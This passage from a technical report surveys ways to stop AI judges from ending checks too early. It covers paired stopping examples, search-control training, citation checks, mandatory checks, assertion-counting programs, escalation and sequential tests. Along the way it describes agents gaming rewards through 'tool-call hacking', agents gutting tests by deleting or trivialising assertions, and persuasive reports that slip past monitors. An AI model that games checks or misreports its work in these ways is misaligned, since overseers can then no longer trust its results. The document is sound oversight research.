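The researchers looked for a point where one question and its answer raised a diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%. They used the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop. They then replaced the last question and answer with a pair that left the success rate below 30%, to create an example of when to continue. Both conversations had the same length and nearly the same content. A stronger model explained each decision, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the examples and explanations.

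A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as conversations grew longer, whatever they contained. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop just after the important answer. On 102 new conversations, half of which called for stopping, the untrained model chose correctly 57% of the time. Training on the pairs raised this to 85% without explanations and 66% with them. The explanations made the model's stopping less abrupt, but their benefit is less clear than the benefit of the pairs. The full method also did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, though its advantage was smaller on skin conditions it had not seen in training.

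Liu, Qu and colleagues tested the method on diagnosis and mathematics, not on judges. For test conversions, both examples in a pair could contain the same confident report and five checks each. The fifth check would search the whole diff for removed assertions in the "stop" version, and open one more properly converted file in the "continue" version. The judge would then have to learn to go by what the check covered, because the report and the number of checks would be the same in both. The judge would also need some training on its verdict, because the method teaches a model when to stop but not what to ask.

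### Correcting the decision to stop during training

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, intervened while a search agent was learning. Their system, DeepControl, scores each search result by how new it is and how much it helps to answer the question:

utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Here ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. If several results in a row have low utility, the system inserts the message "Stop searching". If the agent tries to answer while recent results are still useful and the evidence does not yet point clearly to the right answer, the system prompts it to search once more. A separate control at first shows only the title and first sentence of each source and guides the agent to open the useful ones. The researchers gradually reduce the share of training runs with these messages to zero, so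 the agent has to work without them when it is used.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks was 41.1% with both controls, 38.0% without the messages about stopping and continuing, and 30.3% with neither control. Training also changed how much the agent searched. Compared with the agent with neither control, searches per question fell from 2.0 to 1.6 on a benchmark of mostly simple questions and rose from 1.8 to 2.4 on one whose questions each require several facts.

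The researchers then tested the agent's stopping points by adding a search or removing the last one, which is close to forced continuation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the agent's own stopping point | One more search | Without the last search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

On average, the agent's last search was very useful, and one extra search after it did slight harm. The agent may still have stopped too soon on some questions, and a second extra search might have helped where the first did not.

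Nobody appears to have tried this on judges. It should suit them in one respect, because the standard version of the system needs the right answer during training, and a developer who plants faults knows the correct verdict. Measuring utility would be harder, because a clean test file is useful evidence for passing a conversion but may provide very little information about the other 39 files.

### Requiring evidence for each claim

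A harness can refuse a verdict until the judge has cited evidence for every important claim. For example, if an agent has converted a set of tests, the claim "all files still contain their assertions" might require a search of the diff, and "all tests pass" might require a new test run. This rule prevents a judge from accepting the agent's report without looking, but the judge can still look only to satisfy the rule.

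*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in search agents, called "tool-call hacking". An agent earns its reward by making calls in the right format and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return, so changing the results wouldn't change the answer. The agent may also end up using one tool for everything.

Their protocol gives each retrieved passage an ID. After every search, the agent has to say whether the result was useful and, if so, cite the passages it relies on. Each step earns +1 if the citations exist and match that statement, and −1 if they don't. An agent could still cite a genuine passage and ignore it, so the system also alters some cited evidence during training and rewards the agent for changing its assessment accordingly.

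A developer could test a judge's citations in the same way. The harness would replace a diff that deletes assertions with a clean one and rerun the judge. If the judge gives the same verdict and the same reasons, the diff probably didn't influence the verdict. Testing every case would double much of the work, so testing a sample makes more sense. Ma and colleagues tested their protocol on agents that search for information, not on judges.

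### Mandatory first checks

A harness can also require certain checks at the start of every case. A small 2026 experiment shows how this can go wrong. A researcher gave an AuditBench investigator, based on a Claude Sonnet model, access to a specialist judge that scored text for signs of misbehaviour. The specialist had only 2 billion parameters and was very cheap to run. The researcher hoped it would point the investigator in the right direction early and so shorten the investigation.

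When the choice was left to the investigator, it called the specialist about six times per run, with the first call about 27% of the way through. In 98% of these calls, it used the specialist to score a single response that it had just obtained while testing its own idea, and so to confirm a direction it had already chosen.

The researcher then instructed the investigator to use the specialist early. The investigator moved its first call up to 15% of the way through and more than doubled its number of calls. Its success rate was 60%, compared with 48% without the specialist, but the difference could be due to chance. The investigator also took about 48 rounds instead of 40, which raised the cost by 17%. Nearly all the money went on the larger model that called the specialist, while the specialist itself accounted for no more than about 0.02% of the total.

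With 25 runs for each of several behaviours, the overall improvement disappeared. The specialist helped with one behaviour that the investigator had struggled to identify, but lowered success on another, a secret loyalty, apparently by leading the investigator away from a correct idea. The specialist had been trained on both behaviours. It had no clear effect on two behaviours that were not in its training.

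A mandatory check is more likely to help if its result is decisive on its own and the judge doesn't need extra turns to get it. For example, the harness could search the diff for removed assertions before the judge starts and put the result in the judge's context.

Even fast mandatory checks add false alarms and can add delay. If ten independent checks each give a false alarm on 5% of good conversions, about 40% of good conversions will trigger at least one. The judge then has to investigate these alarms or flag a lot of good work. When the judge is monitoring a running agent, ten 30-second checks also give the agent five more minutes to do damage, unless the harness runs the checks in parallel or pauses the agent.

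### Replacing judgment with a program

A judge shouldn't have to estimate a fact that a program can compute. The letter-counting case is a simple example, and *Agent-as-a-Judge*, the survey of judges with tools, describes similar designs that search logs or query tables for evidence the judge can cite. To check a test conversion, a short program could list every test and count its assertions before and after. It would cover all 40 files and wouldn't rely on the agent's report.

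The program should only flag files in which the number of assertions has fallen, so that someone can open them. A fall doesn't prove a fault, because an honest conversion may combine four assertions into one. The tests may be broken even when the count is unchanged, since a dishonest conversion may replace an assertion with another that is always true. Someone also has to maintain the program, because a change in file format can make it wrong, as happened with the photo editor in *OpenComputer*. Developers should decide which facts a program can settle rather than leave this to a model, because Rhodes found in *Not Self-Decidable* that models often get it wrong.

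### Sending uncertain cases to a more expensive judge

In escalation, a cheap judge handles most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower or more capable judge. This saves money only if the cheap judge can identify the cases it can't settle.

In this example, 40 of 1,000 conversions are bad. After reading the reports, a cheap judge is unsure about 200 conversions, 24 of which are bad. It is confident that the other 800 are good, but 16 of those are bad. A thorough judge costs 1.5 per case and is always right. As before, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5.

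| Policy | Loss and cost on the 200 unsure cases | On the 800 confident cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the unsure cases, pass the rest | 880 | 1,600 | 2,480 |
| Escalate the unsure cases, pass the rest | 300 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Escalate everything | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

Escalating the unsure cases helps, but the largest loss comes from cases that the cheap judge never escalates. It would be better to send all of these to the thorough judge too, because 2% of the "confident" cases are bad and a check is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1.5%. The developer can't learn that 2% rate from the cheap judge's stated confidence, and so should also escalate a small random sample of the confident cases to estimate it.

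A judge that checks too little because a report persuaded it is likely to be confident, so having it escalate cases when it is unsure is a weak remedy on its own. Adding fixed triggers for escalation, such as deleted tests or changes to permissions, can strengthen it because they don't depend on how persuasive the report is.

### A sequential test around the judge

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply a relative of Wald's test to a judge that scores an agent's run after every step. If a monitor flags a run whenever one score falls below a fixed line, each further step gives it another chance to raise a false alarm. E-valuator instead considers the whole series of scores so far:

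M(t) = P(scores up to step t | the run will fail) / P(scores up to step t | the run will succeed)

The monitor flags the run when M(t) passes a threshold. Wald's basic test assumes that observations are independent, but scores from successive steps of one run usually aren't, so E-valuator uses past runs with known outcomes to learn the ratio for the full series of scores. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the scores so far suggest that this one has a 20% chance of success, M(t) is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

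If the ratio were exact, a threshold of 1/α (10 for a 10% limit) would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, however long the run lasted. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues took a separate set of successful runs and set the threshold using the highest value M(t) reached in each. By their formula, the test can't flag anything unless that set has at least 49 runs for a 10% limit on false alarms, or at least 765 for a 1% limit.

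On one question-answering benchmark, with false alarms limited to 40%, the method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. The judge's raw scores flagged 84% of failures but also 60% of successes. On a mathematics benchmark, stopping bad runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the text. The experiments used AI judges, but with false-alarm rates much higher than would be acceptable for most monitoring.

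E-valuator adds no checks of its own. If the judge gives high scores to a failing run because its report is convincing, M(t) stays low and the monitor doesn't flag it. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, which may stop being true when the developer changes the agent.

The same approach could more directly address judges that check too little. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a developer can swap the two hypotheses and limit misses instead. A judge could then pass a case only once the results of its checks were sufficiently more likely if the work was good than if it was bad. Otherwise, it would have to keep checking or escalate the case.

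### Matching the remedy to the cause

The harness rule that cut off searches after five useless results corrected agents that searched too long. A judge that stops too soon needs a rule that makes it check more, and the right rule depends on why it stops.

| Cause | Remedy | Main costs | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward makes skipping pay | Penalise misses at their real cost; credit evidence only with a correct verdict | Many cases with known verdicts; calls made for show | Related rewards on judges comparing answers |
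| The judge stops because of length or habit | Paired examples; corrections during training | Labelled stopping points; uncertain transfer to new cases | Diagnosis, mathematics and search agents |
| The judge never starts an important check | Required evidence; mandatory first checks | Delay, false alarms and false leads; no help with unlisted faults | Search agents and an AuditBench investigator |
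| The judge looks in the wrong place | A program that returns the decisive fact | Maintenance; errors when formats change | Judges and fixed programs |
| The judge can't settle the case | Escalation | The second judge's time; confident mistakes | Some judges already route cases |
| A fixed threshold raises too many alarms | A sequential test | Past runs with known outcomes; no new evidence | Judges scoring agents' steps |

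Making a judge keep checking after it would have stopped, and giving it the decisive evidence in a separate run, can help a developer find out why it fails. If the judge stops too soon, it needs a better stopping rule. If it chooses the wrong checks, it needs a program or a required check, and if it misreads evidence, it needs training in reading evidence or a stronger model.

Harness rules take effect immediately and work even if the judge doesn't understand why, so they suit faults that a developer can name in advance. Training is slower but could teach a judge to pursue problems that nobody listed. However, a reward that penalises fruitless checks, as the auditors' evaluators did, could cancel the rules' benefit, so a developer who requires a check should exempt it from any penalty for tool calls.
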